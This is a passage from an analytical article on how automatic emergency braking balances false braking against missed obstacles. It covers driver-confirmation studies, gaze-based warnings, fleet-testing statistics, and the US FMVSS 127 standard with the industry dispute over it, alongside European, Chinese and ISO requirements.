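Suppose drivers who are watching the road answer "no" to 99% of false detections and to 2% of real obstacles. If the probability p that the obstacle is real was 1% before the question, a "no" lowers it to about 0.02%, which is below the earlier threshold of 0.1%, so the system should not brake. But if p was 50%, a "no" lowers it only to about 2%, and the system should still brake. With these figures, a "no" can change the decision only if p starts between 0.1% and about 5%.

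The range almost disappears in darkness or glare. If drivers miss half of the real obstacles in those conditions, a "no" can justify withholding only when p starts below about 0.2%.

Asking also takes the driver's attention away from the road. At 100 km/h, the car travels 56 metres during a two-second glance at a screen. If the obstacle is real, the question may delay braking that the driver would have done unprompted.

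### Questions that can wait

Explicit confirmation works much better when the car is safe while it waits for the answer. Suppose a cruise control that reads speed limit signs is holding 110 km/h on a motorway when its camera reads a 60 sign that belongs to an exit. If the car adopts the limit automatically, it slows by 50 km/h in fast traffic. If it displays the limit and waits for the driver to press a button, it keeps its speed, and the driver can take as long as they like to decide. With this design, the car may exceed a genuine new limit until the driver accepts it, but the driver is responsible for the speed anyway.

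Traffic lights need the opposite arrangement, because driving on is dangerous if the camera has misread the light. The car can prepare to stop at every light and continue only if the driver confirms that it is green. A gentle stop from 50 km/h at 2.5 m/s² takes 39 metres, so if the car asks 80 metres before the line, the driver has three seconds to answer before it begins to slow. If the driver misses the question at a green light, the car makes a needless but gentle stop. But confirming can become a habit, and a driver who has correctly confirmed hundreds of green lights may confirm a red one without looking properly.

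#### Will the pedestrian cross?

Kuribayashi and colleagues tested confirmation on the harder judgement of whether a person standing at the roadside is about to step out. Their interface is for automated vehicles with a human operator, so the results apply only partly to driver assistance. It divides the work in a way that suits doubtful detections generally. The software treats every ambiguous pedestrian as a danger and slows the vehicle unless the operator overrides it. The operator only has to dismiss false threats, not find ones the software has missed, because people are bad at continuous monitoring and tend to make errors when rushed.

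The experiment used a driving simulator in which the car travelled at 40 to 50 km/h on a two-lane city street. Eighteen licensed drivers, aged 22 to 55, played Tetris on a phone while the car drove itself. After 90 to 120 seconds, an alarm prompted them to judge a pedestrian. Some pedestrians stood beside a parked vehicle, looking at a phone or facing away from the road, and had no intention of crossing. Others crossed once the car had stopped.

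The request came six seconds before the car was due to begin braking. The car would brake at 0.25 g from about 50 metres away and stop 10 metres short of the pedestrian. At 50 km/h, the request therefore came about 133 metres, or 9.6 seconds, before the car would have reached the pedestrian, which is far more time than any emergency brake has. A late answer only slowed the car, by about 9 km/h for every second of braking, and did not cause a collision.

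Each participant tried four ways of responding:

| Method | What the participant did if the pedestrian would not cross |
|---|---|
| Accelerator only | Pressed the pedal to keep the car's speed |
| Accelerator with display | The same, with a screen showing what the software had recognised |
| Button | Pressed a button on the steering wheel to change the prediction to "not cross" |
| Touchscreen | Touched the highlighted pedestrian on the screen to change the prediction |

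Responses were most accurate with the touchscreen and least accurate with the button. When the pedestrian was going to cross, people using the button wrongly let the car drive on twice as often as people using the touchscreen. Adding a display to the accelerator made responses less accurate. Kuribayashi and colleagues conclude that a separate screen divides people's attention, and that showing the pedestrian and taking the answer in the same place solves the problem. Whether asking a question worked better than letting people use the accelerator therefore depended on the design of the interface.

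Even the touchscreen's advantage is uncertain. Speed fluctuation differed significantly between the methods (p = 0.028), but minimum speed, average speed and shortest time to collision did not. If all four methods were equally good and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference among the four measures would be about 19%.

#### How accurate the answers must be

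Wrongly dismissing a detection can be so harmful that even a small error rate outweighs the benefit of fewer needless slowdowns. Suppose that 20% of ambiguous pedestrians are about to cross, that drivers correctly dismiss 90% of the others, and that hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down needlessly. For every 100 pedestrians, asking the driver then prevents 72 needless slowdowns. If drivers wrongly dismiss a share e of the 20 who are about to cross, the harm is equivalent to 20 × e × 1,000 needless slowdowns, so asking is worthwhile only if e is below 0.36%.

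The experiment involved about 54 encounters for each method (18 people, three each). The button produced twice as many errors with crossing pedestrians as the touchscreen, so the touchscreen must have produced at least one, an error rate of about 2% or more. That is at least five times the limit in the example. People in a simulator who have just put down a game may be more careless than drivers facing a real pedestrian, but the limit allows very few errors.

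If an independent emergency brake prevented 90% of the harm from wrong answers, the acceptable error rate would rise to 3.6%. Kuribayashi and colleagues planned such a safeguard but did not build it for their experiment, in which the participant's answer always prevailed. They also placed only one ambiguous pedestrian in view at a time and took the pedestrians' positions and predicted intentions directly from the simulator. On a busy shopping street, real perception software might need the driver's confirmation about dozens of people.

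### If no answer comes

Drivers will miss some questions, so designers have to choose in advance what the system does when it gets no answer. A distracted driver's silence is almost no evidence about whether the obstacle is real, so it should not change the system's estimate of how likely that is. By default, the system should therefore do whatever it would have done if it could not ask.

| Doubtful recognition | What the car does without an answer | Cost if the default is wrong |
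|---|---|---|
| New speed limit | Keeps its set speed | The car exceeds the limit until the driver acts |
| Traffic light | Slows down and stops at the line | A needless, gentle stop |
| Pedestrian who may cross | Slows down and gives way | A needless, gentle slowdown |
| Obstacle near the last braking point | Brakes fully if p is above the threshold | A false emergency braking |

The driver's deadline to answer should depend on distance and speed rather than a fixed number of seconds. If a car detects a pedestrian late and gives the driver six seconds to answer, it may pass the last point where it could brake in time before the six seconds end. Uber's later software classified the pedestrian in Tempe from 88 metres away, a good result for a night-time street. At 50 km/h, even that distance would leave only 2.7 seconds before the car had to begin the gentle braking used in the Kuribayashi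 experiment.

The driver should also be able to correct an answer, because a pedestrian who was not going to cross may change their mind. In the experiment, participants could switch the prediction back and forth until the car had passed the pedestrian. Kuribayashi and colleagues also suggest combining the answer with driver monitoring, so that the software's own prediction takes priority when the driver is not concentrating.

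### Inferring the driver's judgement

A system that monitors the driver can use what the driver is already doing instead of waiting for an answer, but its interpretation of that behaviour is a guess.

#### Gaze

In *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance*, Biswas, Gideon and colleagues (2024) built a forward collision warning that accounts for where the driver has been looking. They assume that a driver who looks away imagines the car ahead continuing at the speed it had when last seen. The more the car's speed has changed since then, the less accurate the driver's picture is.

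They start from a standard formula for the distance at which to warn, which assumes that the vehicle ahead may brake as hard as it can at any moment, and add one term for inattention. In its usual form, with the new term at the end, this is

warning distance = v·r + v²/(2a) − v_f²/(2a_f) + α·(v_seen − v_f)

Here v is the car's speed, r the driver's reaction time and a the car's maximum deceleration. The vehicle ahead has speed v_f and maximum deceleration a_f, and v_seen is its speed when the driver last saw it. The researchers set α to about 1.8 by trial. The last term is zero if the driver is watching. If the vehicle ahead slows from 100 to 80 km/h while the driver looks at a phone, the warning distance grows by about 10 metres. If the vehicle ahead speeds up, the warning comes later.

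The test material came from 37 people around Boston who each drove a car with a collision warning for four weeks. The cars issued 2,033 warnings, and analysts had rated 92% of them as either a nuisance or issued when a crash was unlikely. Biswas and colleagues selected 60 episodes, about half of them with a distracted driver, and asked three observers whether a warning had been necessary in each. The published rates correspond to 15 episodes that needed a warning and 31 that did not, so they seem to cover only 46 of the 60.

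| Method | Necessary warnings given (of 15) | Needless warnings given (of 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 6 (40%) | 5 (16%) |
| Standard formula with gaze term | 11 (73%) | 9 (29%) |
| Time spent looking away, ignoring traffic | 9 (60%) | 12 (39%) |
| Looking away and standard formula must both call for a warning | 1 (7%) | 0 |
| Neural network that forecasts traffic | 14 (93%) | 29 (94%) |
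| The same network with gaze | 14 (93%) | 26 (84%) |

Compared with the standard formula, the gaze term gave five more necessary warnings and four more needless ones. Biswas and colleagues claim a significant reduction in false positives, but false positives fell only for the neural network and in comparison with the production system, which had by definition warned in every episode. The results are also imprecise because there were only 15 necessary warnings. The true rate behind 11 out of 15 could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 89%.

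Requiring both inattention and danger removed all the needless warnings, but it also removed all but one of the necessary ones. The same thing happens when a system requires two sensors to agree before it brakes. The gaze term also did not help when the driver was looking at the road but failed to act, although the observers wanted a warning in some of these cases.

All of these warnings concerned real vehicles. The formula cannot handle a false detection, where the driver has seen nothing because nothing is there. To judge such a case, the system would need to determine that the driver had looked at the right spot since the detection began and would have noticed an object there. A camera can measure where the driver looked, but not whether the driver would have noticed an object.

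Using the driver's gaze to warn or brake earlier is safer than using it to withhold braking. If the monitor mistakes an attentive driver for a distracted one, the driver gets a needless early warning, but if it mistakes a distracted driver for an attentive one and the system holds back, the car may not brake at all. *Key Human Factors Development Principles for DMS Enhanced Collision Avoidance System Development*, by Ljung Aust, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars, likewise describes adjusting warnings or interventions when a driver is inattentive, disengaged or impaired.

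#### Feet and steering

Researchers have also tried to directly detect a driver's intention to brake. Wang and colleagues review several methods. Cameras can follow the driver's foot, but the footwell needs lighting. Sensors on the scalp or legs can pick up the signals that precede braking, but few people would wear them in a car. Their own model predicts braking from the traffic situation and needs no extra equipment, but they restricted it to following a vehicle within 120 metres on a nearly straight road, without steering.

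They also propose that the system warn the driver when the model predicts that the driver will not brake, which is safer than using such predictions to withhold braking. A wrong prediction then causes an unnecessary or missing warning, but the emergency brake is still available.

Steering gives even less notice. Esquer and colleagues calculate that a car travelling at 60 km/h can still swerve around a stationary car up to 1.4 metres past the last point where braking would avoid a collision. A driver who waits that long starts steering 0.08 seconds after the system had to decide. Earlier steering is more informative, but an inattentive driver may also drift sideways.

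#### The accelerator

Some designs withhold emergency braking when the car is accelerating. DRIVE's *Automatic Emergency Braking for a Path-Crossing Target* (2023) describes one for when another road user crosses the car's path. If the car's acceleration exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the braking signal to avoid false braking during deliberate manoeuvres. It can also require part of the other road user to be within a defined suppression zone before it blocks the signal.

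The physics partly supports this. Suppose a driver turning across an oncoming lane has 10 metres left to clear at 18 km/h. This takes 2 seconds at constant speed, but 1.4 seconds if the driver accelerates at 3 m/s². In the shorter time, an oncoming car at 50 km/h travels about 8 metres less. Software that assumes constant speed may therefore predict a collision that will not happen. Including the acceleration in the prediction would correct that error without blocking the brakes altogether.

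However, acceleration is ambiguous evidence of what the driver knows. A driver may press the accelerator because the road is empty, because there is enough room to get through, or because they have not seen the motorcycle. In the first two cases, the system should not intervene. In the third, the driver is making the situation worse, and withholding braking removes the last protection. The driver may also press the accelerator by accident.

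Timing helps separate these cases. Take 1,000 doubtful detections, of which 10 are real. Suppose the driver is already pressing the accelerator and keeps pressing it in 60% of the 990 false detections, and in 2 of the 10 real ones because the driver has not noticed the obstacle. If the accelerator is pressed, the probability that the obstacle is real is 2 in 596, or 0.3%. This is lower than the original 1% but still above a threshold of 0.1%, so the system should brake.

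A new press of the accelerator after a warning or after braking has begun is stronger evidence of a false detection, because something has alerted the driver. In the simulator experiment, 22% of drivers pressed the accelerator during a false emergency braking. If the same share did so for the 990 false detections, and only one driver in 200 did so for a real obstacle, the probability that the obstacle was real would fall to about 0.02%, and the system should release the brakes. But if more than about 2% of drivers pressed the accelerator by mistake in front of a real obstacle, the system should keep braking. The experiment could not measure that share because it included no real obstacles.

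The system could make braking harder to override when the evidence for an obstacle is stronger. If only one sensor detects the obstacle, a new, deliberate press of the accelerator should be enough to cancel braking. If several independent checks confirm it, the system could require an action that is harder to do by accident, such as pressing the pedal to the floor.

### How a system's errors change its driver

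All three methods rely on a driver who is paying attention and takes the system seriously. The system's past errors affect both. Mahr (2010) summarises research showing that more false alarms reduce compliance, so people respond to alerts later or ignore them, while more misses reduce reliance, so people check the situation more closely themselves.

Drivers are used to disregarding warnings. The Boston cars issued 55 warnings per driver in four weeks, about two a day, and analysts thought a crash was possible in only about four of the 55. Research by Kass, published by the University of Würzburg, puts the share of unnecessary alarms in naturalistic driving studies at about half. In those cases, the algorithm had worked as intended, but drivers responded little or not at all. The two shares differ partly because the first is based on whether a crash was possible and the second on how drivers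 responded. A warning can be useful even if a crash was unlikely, and a driver may not respond to it because they were already slowing down.

Lower compliance matters most when the system leaves the braking to the driver. If a warning gives a driver at 50 km/h just enough time to stop, hesitating for half a second means hitting the obstacle at about 40 km/h. Automatic braking does not depend on the driver's compliance, although false braking may lead drivers to switch it off. An explicit question depends on compliance completely, because a driver who has learned that the detections it asks about are usually false will soon answer "no" from habit.

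#### Are drivers safer with a system that misses more?

In *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020), Fu, Johns and colleagues had 48 people drive through a simulated suburb with an emergency braking system that missed hazards, worked perfectly or gave false alarms. The drivers then faced a failure that could have been fatal. Those with less sensitive systems had been more vigilant and handled the failure better. Drivers also performed significantly worse at higher levels of automation, whichever kind of error the system made.

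Reliance may explain this result. Drivers who have seen the system miss something keep watching the road, while drivers whose system was perfect or overcautious have had no reason to. The Uber operator, who looked up about one second before impact, is an extreme example of what can happen when automation seldom fails.

If the 48 participants were divided equally, each kind of system was tested with about 16 people. An experiment with groups that small can reliably detect only very large differences, of about one standard deviation, and significant results from small experiments tend to exaggerate the true effect. The setting also differs from ordinary driver assistance. Fu and colleagues describe the vehicle as having Level 3 automation, in which the car does the driving, although they required participants to watch for failures.

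Drivers who cope better with failures can still be less safe overall if their system is less sensitive, because it fails more often. Suppose one system handles 95% of hazards and its driver avoids 40% of the rest, so 3% end in a collision. A less sensitive system handles 80%, and its more vigilant driver avoids 70% of the rest, so 6% end in a collision. To match the first system's collision rate, the vigilant driver would have to avoid 85% of the hazards the system missed. The experiment supports the claim that drivers adapt to misses, but it does not justify adding misses to keep them alert.

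The lesson also depends on drivers experiencing misses often enough to learn from them. Simulator studies pack rare events into a short time, as in one by NHTSA where 60 drivers met two situations in 35 minutes that adaptive cruise control could not handle. On the road, at the illustrative rate of 10 emergencies per million kilometres, someone who drives 15,000 km a year needs emergency braking about once in seven years. Even if the system missed half of these emergencies, the driver would experience a miss only about once in 13 years, and that miss might result in a crash. With 1,000 false detections per million kilometres, the same driver would experience up to 15 a year. Drivers on the road can therefore learn about false alarms from experience, but hardly about misses.

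Experiencing one severe failure may not teach drivers much either. Fu's thesis, *Human operator-autonomous vehicle interactions with system bias and transitions of control* (2019), also examined failures in which an automated vehicle handed control back to its driver. The severity of the first failure did not seem to affect how well people handled a later one, but whether an alarm sounded made a significant difference. A system that does not brake for a doubtful detection should therefore still alert the driver while there is time to respond, but not so often that drivers start to ignore the alerts.

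## How the two errors are tested and what regulations demand

Engineers can test for missed obstacles on a track by driving at a soft dummy car or pedestrian and recording whether the test car stops. They can repeat this many times in an afternoon. False braking is harder to stage because nobody knows in advance which shadow, bridge or parked van will cause it, so engineers have to look for it over long distances on real roads.

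### How far a test fleet must drive

Suppose false brakings occur independently, at an average rate of r per kilometre. The chance of driving D kilometres without one is e^(−rD). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, a fleet must drive so far that a system with exactly that rate would get through without a false braking only 5% of the time:

D = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

To show that false braking occurs less than once per 100,000 km, the fleet needs to drive about 300,000 km without a single false braking. If one occurs, the distance needed rises to about 474,000 km in total.

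Good systems can easily fail such a test. A system that brakes falsely once per 200,000 km is twice as good as the target, but has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 km without a false braking. To pass 95% of the time, a system would need a true rate of about one false braking per 5.8 million km.

A target of one false braking per 100,000 km is also lenient. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year would experience one about every seven years, but a million such cars would produce 150,000 a year. Showing a rate below one per 10 million km takes 30 million km of driving, and strictly speaking the count starts again whenever the software changes. Carmakers can avoid some of this driving by recording sensor data once and replaying it through each new version. They can also have a system log its decisions in customers' cars without braking, as Li Auto did.

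The kind of road matters as much as the distance. The simplified emergency brake that Betschinske and Peters ran on drone recordings never triggered in 35,961 km of highway driving. By the formula, it would trigger less than once per 12,000 km there. The same software triggered about once every 7 km at intersections and roundabouts, counting only events with complete recordings.

Road testing is even less practical for missed obstacles. To show with 95% confidence that a system responds to at least 99% of real emergencies, engineers need 299 emergencies without a miss. At an illustrative rate of 10 emergencies per million kilometres, that takes about 30 million km of driving. Engineers can stage 299 emergencies on a test track in days, but the result holds only for the targets and conditions they chose.

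### Deciding which recorded brakings were false

After a long test drive, engineers usually watch the recordings and judge which brakings the situation required. Their verdicts depend on what they take "required" to mean, and vary from one engineer to another.

Betschinske and Peters had three people with automotive engineering backgrounds rate simulated braking events on a five-point scale. All three gave the same answer in 73% of cases when asked whether the braking was correct overall. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.70. Researchers generally regard values above 0.80 as strong.

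The raters saw only boxes moving on a map, not the view from the driver's seat, which probably lowered their agreement. But they also missed obvious cases, catching between 50% and 97% of the recordings in which two road users' boxes overlapped, even though they had instructions to flag all of them.

#### Comparing the prediction with what happened

Betschinske and Peters propose a method for assessing emergency braking that doesn't rely on anyone's opinion, which they call the prediction divergence principle. An emergency brake acts because it has predicted a collision. The method compares that prediction with the recorded behavior of the other road user afterward.

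The driver may have braked as well, so the absence of a crash does not show whether the system's braking was justified. The software therefore simulates a car that follows the real car's path but keeps the acceleration the real car had when the system made its prediction, as if the driver had noticed nothing. The other road user moves as recorded. The braking counts as true if the outlines of the simulated car and the other road user touch within the prediction period of up to five seconds, and as false otherwise.

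A system might brake for a pedestrian walking towards the kerb. If the pedestrian stops there, a hypothetical car that does not brake would drive past, so the braking was false. The braking was true if the pedestrian walks on and the real driver brakes just in time, because the hypothetical car would hit the pedestrian.

The researchers applied this to five sets of drone recordings in which cars drove about 58,600 km. Their simplified system triggered 358 times. They dropped 108 events because one of the road users left the recorded area too early, and another 46 because of possible errors in the data. Of the remaining 204, the rule classified 36 as true and 168 as false. They then showed the raters each classification and asked whether they agreed.

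| Raters who agreed at least somewhat | Brakings the rule called true | Brakings the rule called false |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41.7% | 91.7% |
| At least two of three | 94.5% | 97.6% |

Seeing the verdict first may have influenced the raters. But their earlier, independent ratings also differed less from the rule on average (0.31 points on the five-point scale) than from one another (0.40 points). The figures are high partly because most of the brakings were clearly unnecessary.

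The disagreements show where the rule is crude. In 18 of the 21 disputed "true" cases, the driver was still accelerating or had just begun to brake lightly, and a change in acceleration of much less than 1 m/s² would have prevented the collision. The rule counts these easily avoidable collisions the same as certain ones. All 15 disputed "false" cases involved someone passing very close to a pedestrian, cyclist or other road user without touching them. Many drivers would want the car to brake in those cases.

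Betschinske and Peters designed the rule so that when it errs, it labels necessary brakings as false. This helps avoid understating false braking, but a system trained on the same labels to decide which detections to dismiss would learn to ignore some real dangers. They advise using the rule alongside human judgement until they have refined it.

They also tested it with nearly perfect perception, since the simulated system took everyone's position from the drone data. Obstacles that don't exist raise a further problem, because a real test car records only what its own sensors report. If the car drives straight through the phantom obstacle, the recording shows an overlap without a crash, and the rule correctly classifies the braking as false. But if the driver stops and the phantom stays on the sensors, the hypothetical car runs into it and the braking may count as true. Catching that case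 would require an independent sensor or a video check.

#### City buses in London

False braking is a particular concern on city buses because it can injure standing passengers. Gong and Wang (2026) built software that searches bus recordings for false braking, described in *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology with Volvo Buses. The recordings came from 20 buses on regular London routes between December 2023 and May 2026. The emergency braking system ran without applying the brakes, so they simulated how strongly each bus would have slowed, using a brake model fitted to seven test-track events.

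The software keeps an event if the bus was moving faster than 10 km/h and the simulated braking reached at least 1.5 m/s². It then calls the event false if either of two conditions holds:

- The time to collision was above a limit, which is 1.4 seconds or v/(2 × 3 m/s²), whichever is larger. Above the limit, the bus could still have waited and stopped with braking of 3 m/s².
- The driver did not brake within 1.2 seconds of the moment when the system would have acted.

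Of 123 events, 63 were false and 60 true. Of the false events, 21 met only the first condition, 21 met only the second and 21 met both.

The first condition measures whether braking came too early, not whether an object was there. In 38 events the sensors had a target, but the time to collision was above the limit. In most of these the system simply braked too early, and checking whether the object existed would not have prevented them.

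The second condition is more doubtful, because a driver's failure to brake can mean either that the road was clear or that the driver was looking elsewhere. Conversely, a driver who happens to brake for a bus stop can make a phantom detection look real. If the 21 events that met only this condition were true detections, the false share would fall from 51% to 34%. The classification often depends on this condition, because the software could calculate a valid time to collision for only 57 of the 123 events.

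The two studies' shares of false brakings (82% and 51%) are not comparable because they come from different systems, traffic and definitions. Neither share is a rate per kilometre.

### The American standard

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024 for vehicles up to 4,536 kg, sets requirements for both errors. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) requires a car to warn its driver and brake automatically to avoid hitting the target. The emergency brake must operate between 10 and 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and between 10 and 73 km/h for pedestrians, but the track tests cover narrower ranges.

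| Target | Speeds at which the car must avoid contact |
|---|---|
| Stopped car | 10–80 km/h by itself, 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h by itself, 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes |
| Car 12–40 m ahead that brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 and 80 km/h |
| Adult crossing the road | 10–60 km/h |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h |
| Adult standing in the lane | 10–55 km/h |
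| Adult walking along the lane | 10–65 km/h |

In tests that include driver braking, a robot presses the brake pedal one second after the warning, hard enough to decelerate the car at about 0.4 g. The often-quoted requirement to avoid a collision at 100 km/h therefore assumes that the driver has responded to the warning. The car must avoid a collision without driver braking only at speeds up to 80 km/h. Testers repeat several of the pedestrian scenarios in near darkness, with low and high beams.

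#### The two false-activation tests

Two tests check for false braking, both in daylight at 80 km/h. In the first, the car drives over a steel plate 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick, like those road crews lay over trenches. The plate reflects radar strongly but is harmless to drive over. In the second, the car passes between two parked dummy cars 4.5 metres apart. The car does each test with and without the driver braking.

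The car fails if it adds 0.25 g (2.45 m/s²) or more of deceleration to the driver's own braking. A car could brake at just under 0.25 g for two seconds before reaching the plate, lose almost 18 km/h, and still pass. Tesla owners have complained about speed losses in this range. A designer who wants the car to brake gently while it checks a doubtful detection could use 0.2 g under this standard, but not 0.3 g.

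Passing the test is weak evidence that a car will rarely brake falsely in traffic. If a car completes all four runs correctly, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate in such runs is 53%. A car that brakes hard for one steel plate in 100 has a 98% chance of passing both plate runs.

The test conditions also exclude most of the situations in which drivers report false braking. Nothing except the test objects may stand within 7.4 metres of the car's path, and the car may not pass under a bridge, sign or gantry. Testers avoid rain, fog and a low sun ahead, and they use a straight, dry road free of debris. A system could therefore pass and still brake for overpass shadows and for guard rails on bends.

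Responding to carmakers who asked it to reconsider the standard, NHTSA (2024) acknowledges that the two tests are not comprehensive. It chose them because it believes they represent the most common situations and known engineering problems. It relies on defect investigations and recalls to address other situations, arguing that false braking varies so much that each case needs individual review.

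That leaves the standard much stricter about missed obstacles. Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow several attempts at each avoidance test, for example by requiring five passes in seven runs, but it refused. To have a 95% chance of passing 20 runs in a row, a car needs a 99.7% chance of passing each one. The easiest way to reach that rate is to brake sooner and on weaker evidence.

#### Switching the system off

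A carmaker may not fit a control that lets ordinary drivers turn off automatic emergency braking or weaken it below the standard. The rule makes exceptions for police vehicles, for towing, for low-range four-wheel drive and for cases where another system would interfere with the emergency braking. After each restart the system must return to its normal setting, unless the driver has left the car in low-range four-wheel drive.

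Carmakers asked NHTSA for permission to fit an off switch, and NHTSA denied it. Without a switch, annoyed drivers cannot turn the system off and lose its benefit, but they also cannot disable a system that brakes falsely.

The car must also notify the driver when it detects a malfunction, including a blocked sensor, or when it has reduced its own performance below the standard. A system that required stronger evidence before braking in heavy rain, because it gave its camera data less weight, might therefore have to show a warning light.

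### Would the standard cause more false braking?

NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, according to National Law Review. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report in French, lists an annual cost of $354 million and a net benefit of $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion over the vehicles' lifetime.

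The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, whose members include GM, Toyota, Volkswagen and Hyundai, argues that the ban on any contact will cause more false braking. To stop in time from higher speeds, a system has to act earlier, when it has less evidence. Toyota added that no system can predict what the driver ahead intends to do. Volkswagen pointed out that a pedestrian may change course after the car has already braked.

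The Alliance also submitted a simulation of a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction. In one version, the car had to respond within 0.35 seconds to avoid contact. The Alliance used this to argue that a human driver following behind could not react as fast and would hit the braking car. A requirement like this also limits how long a system can check a detection before responding. If it spends 0.3 seconds checking that the detection persists, only 0.05 seconds remain.

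NHTSA called the claims largely speculative. It replied that the simulation showed what might happen after false braking but gave no evidence that false braking would become more frequent. The agency conceded that it lacked data to quantify the risk. In its own analysis, it assumed that false braking would stay as common as in the current fleet, and it expected well-designed systems to avoid the problem with redundant sensors and constantly updated tracking. It estimated the benefits at 17 to 21 times the costs, so it thought additional false braking was unlikely to change the result.

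Volkswagen and Toyota proposed a compromise that would allow contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA calculated that, for pedestrians alone, this would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate ones, three more serious ones and one more death each year. The loss would be $179.1 million, or 4.9% of the benefit of pedestrian braking. NHTSA left out any reduction in false braking the compromise might bring, because it had no figure for it.

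The Alliance and NHTSA also disagreed about who should bear the risk. The Alliance said it was unfair to demand more sensitive systems and then recall them for false braking. It compared the problem to early airbags, which injured people because the rules required them to inflate with great force. NHTSA answered that those injuries followed directly from what the rule demanded, whereas no rule requires a car to brake needlessly. It said false braking was more like the airbag inflators that burst because of poor engineering.

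The Alliance is right about the direction of the effect for any given set of sensors and software. NHTSA's assumption of no change holds only if perception improves enough to compensate. Tests at 70 km/h by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety provide some evidence of improvement, as the share of cars that avoided a stationary target in every run rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years. But these tests did not count false braking, so some of the gain may have come from cars braking more readily.

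If one false emergency braking in 1,000 injured somebody, an illustrative figure, the standard would have to cause roughly 24 million additional false brakings a year to offset the 24,000 injuries it prevents. Americans drive about 5 trillion km a year, so that is one per 208,000 km. Carmakers could rule out such a rate by driving prototypes tuned to the standard for a total of about 620,000 km without a false braking, which 50 cars covering 400 km a day would manage in a month. They are better placed than anyone to run that test, but their petitions contained no such data.

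#### The court case and the deadline

In January 2025, the Alliance asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the standard. A month later, under the new administration, the Department of Transportation asked for a pause, and the court agreed. The case was still on hold in spring 2026, according to National Law Review, and the Reuters report described it as pending on 24 November.

On that day the agency proposed to move the deadline for large carmakers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. The public can comment on the proposal for 60 days after formal publication, so the 2029 deadline remained in force in December 2026, although NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the extension sound settled.

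The stated reason concerns missed obstacles. In preliminary government tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. In 2024 the agency had insisted that carmakers could meet the standard by 2029. In the new notice, quoted by Land Line, the agency sees "uncertainty in whether the fleet can comply" and worries that carmakers might be unable to sell some vehicles. It also asks for data on false braking and its risks, which it lacked when it wrote the rule.

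The Alliance welcomed the proposal but wants the requirements themselves changed, saying the cars would otherwise behave erratically. Road-safety campaigners oppose the delay. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls it unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), quoted by Perez (2026) in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. The group also finds it confounding that the same department is speeding up the approval of automated vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking.

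Heavy trucks, for which false braking seems more dangerous, have no comparable American standard yet. Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging* reports that the government planned to publish a revised proposal in July 2026. In late November, Land Line still described the proposal as scheduled.

### Europe and China

The United Nations rule on emergency braking, Regulation No. 152, requires less than the American standard at higher speeds. A passenger car must avoid a stationary car at up to about 40 km/h. Above that speed, it only has to reduce the impact, and a car travelling at 60 km/h may still hit the stationary car at 35 km/h.

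This gives designers more time to check a detection. To stop completely from 60 km/h, a car that brakes at 8.8 m/s² has to start about 0.95 seconds before it would reach the obstacle. To slow to 35 km/h, it can start at 0.62 seconds. That third of a second allows three more frames at ten frames per second. If the rule for pedestrians allowed the same impact speed, some of the people hit at 35 km/h would be seriously injured, so the speeds at which a rule requires full avoidance matter a great deal.

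The regulation requires designers to avoid emergency braking when no collision is imminent. The manufacturer must show the approval authority how its system avoids such braking, largely through safety documentation, but there is no maximum rate of false braking per kilometre. The regulation also allows a small share of failed runs in the avoidance tests, while the American standard allows none. The regulation still penalises missed obstacles more than false braking, because only missed obstacles have numerical limits, but it creates less pressure to brake on weak evidence than the American standard does.

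The European Union's General Safety Regulation, (EU) 2019/2144, makes emergency braking compulsory. The requirement first covered vehicles and obstacles ahead, then pedestrians and cyclists, and the second stage has applied to all new cars since July 2026. Drivers must be able to override the system while it is braking. Unlike the American standard, the EU regulation also lets them switch it off through a sequence of actions, but it must come back on at the next start, so drivers who experience false braking can switch it off for only one trip at a time.

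China has turned its recommended standard for emergency braking in light vehicles, GB/T 39901-2021, into a mandatory one, GB 39901-2025. Like the American standard, it combines avoidance tests on a track with a few staged checks for false responses. Both standards include too few of these checks to establish a low rate of false braking on the road.

Euro NCAP has no legal force, but carmakers design for its star ratings. Its points for emergency braking come mainly from avoiding or softening staged collisions, so cars lose points directly for missing a target, while false braking on public roads mostly loses the maker its customers' goodwill. The 2026 protocols address both errors by also giving credit to cars that use driver monitoring to adapt their warnings and interventions, acting earlier when the driver is distracted and waiting longer when the driver is attentive. Attentive drivers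 then get fewer needless alerts without reducing protection for distracted ones. However, if the monitor misclassifies a distracted driver as attentive, that driver gets help later than before.

### How the ISO standards treat braking that is unintended or missing

Regulations require tests on finished cars, while two international standards govern how engineers analyse hazards during development. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a faulty circuit or a software bug that makes the car brake. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, such as when the radar mistakes a bridge for a stalled car. Most false detections in this field are of the second kind.

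Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each malfunction for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Together, the ratings determine how rigorously engineers must guard against the malfunction, on a scale that starts at ordinary quality management and rises through levels A to D.

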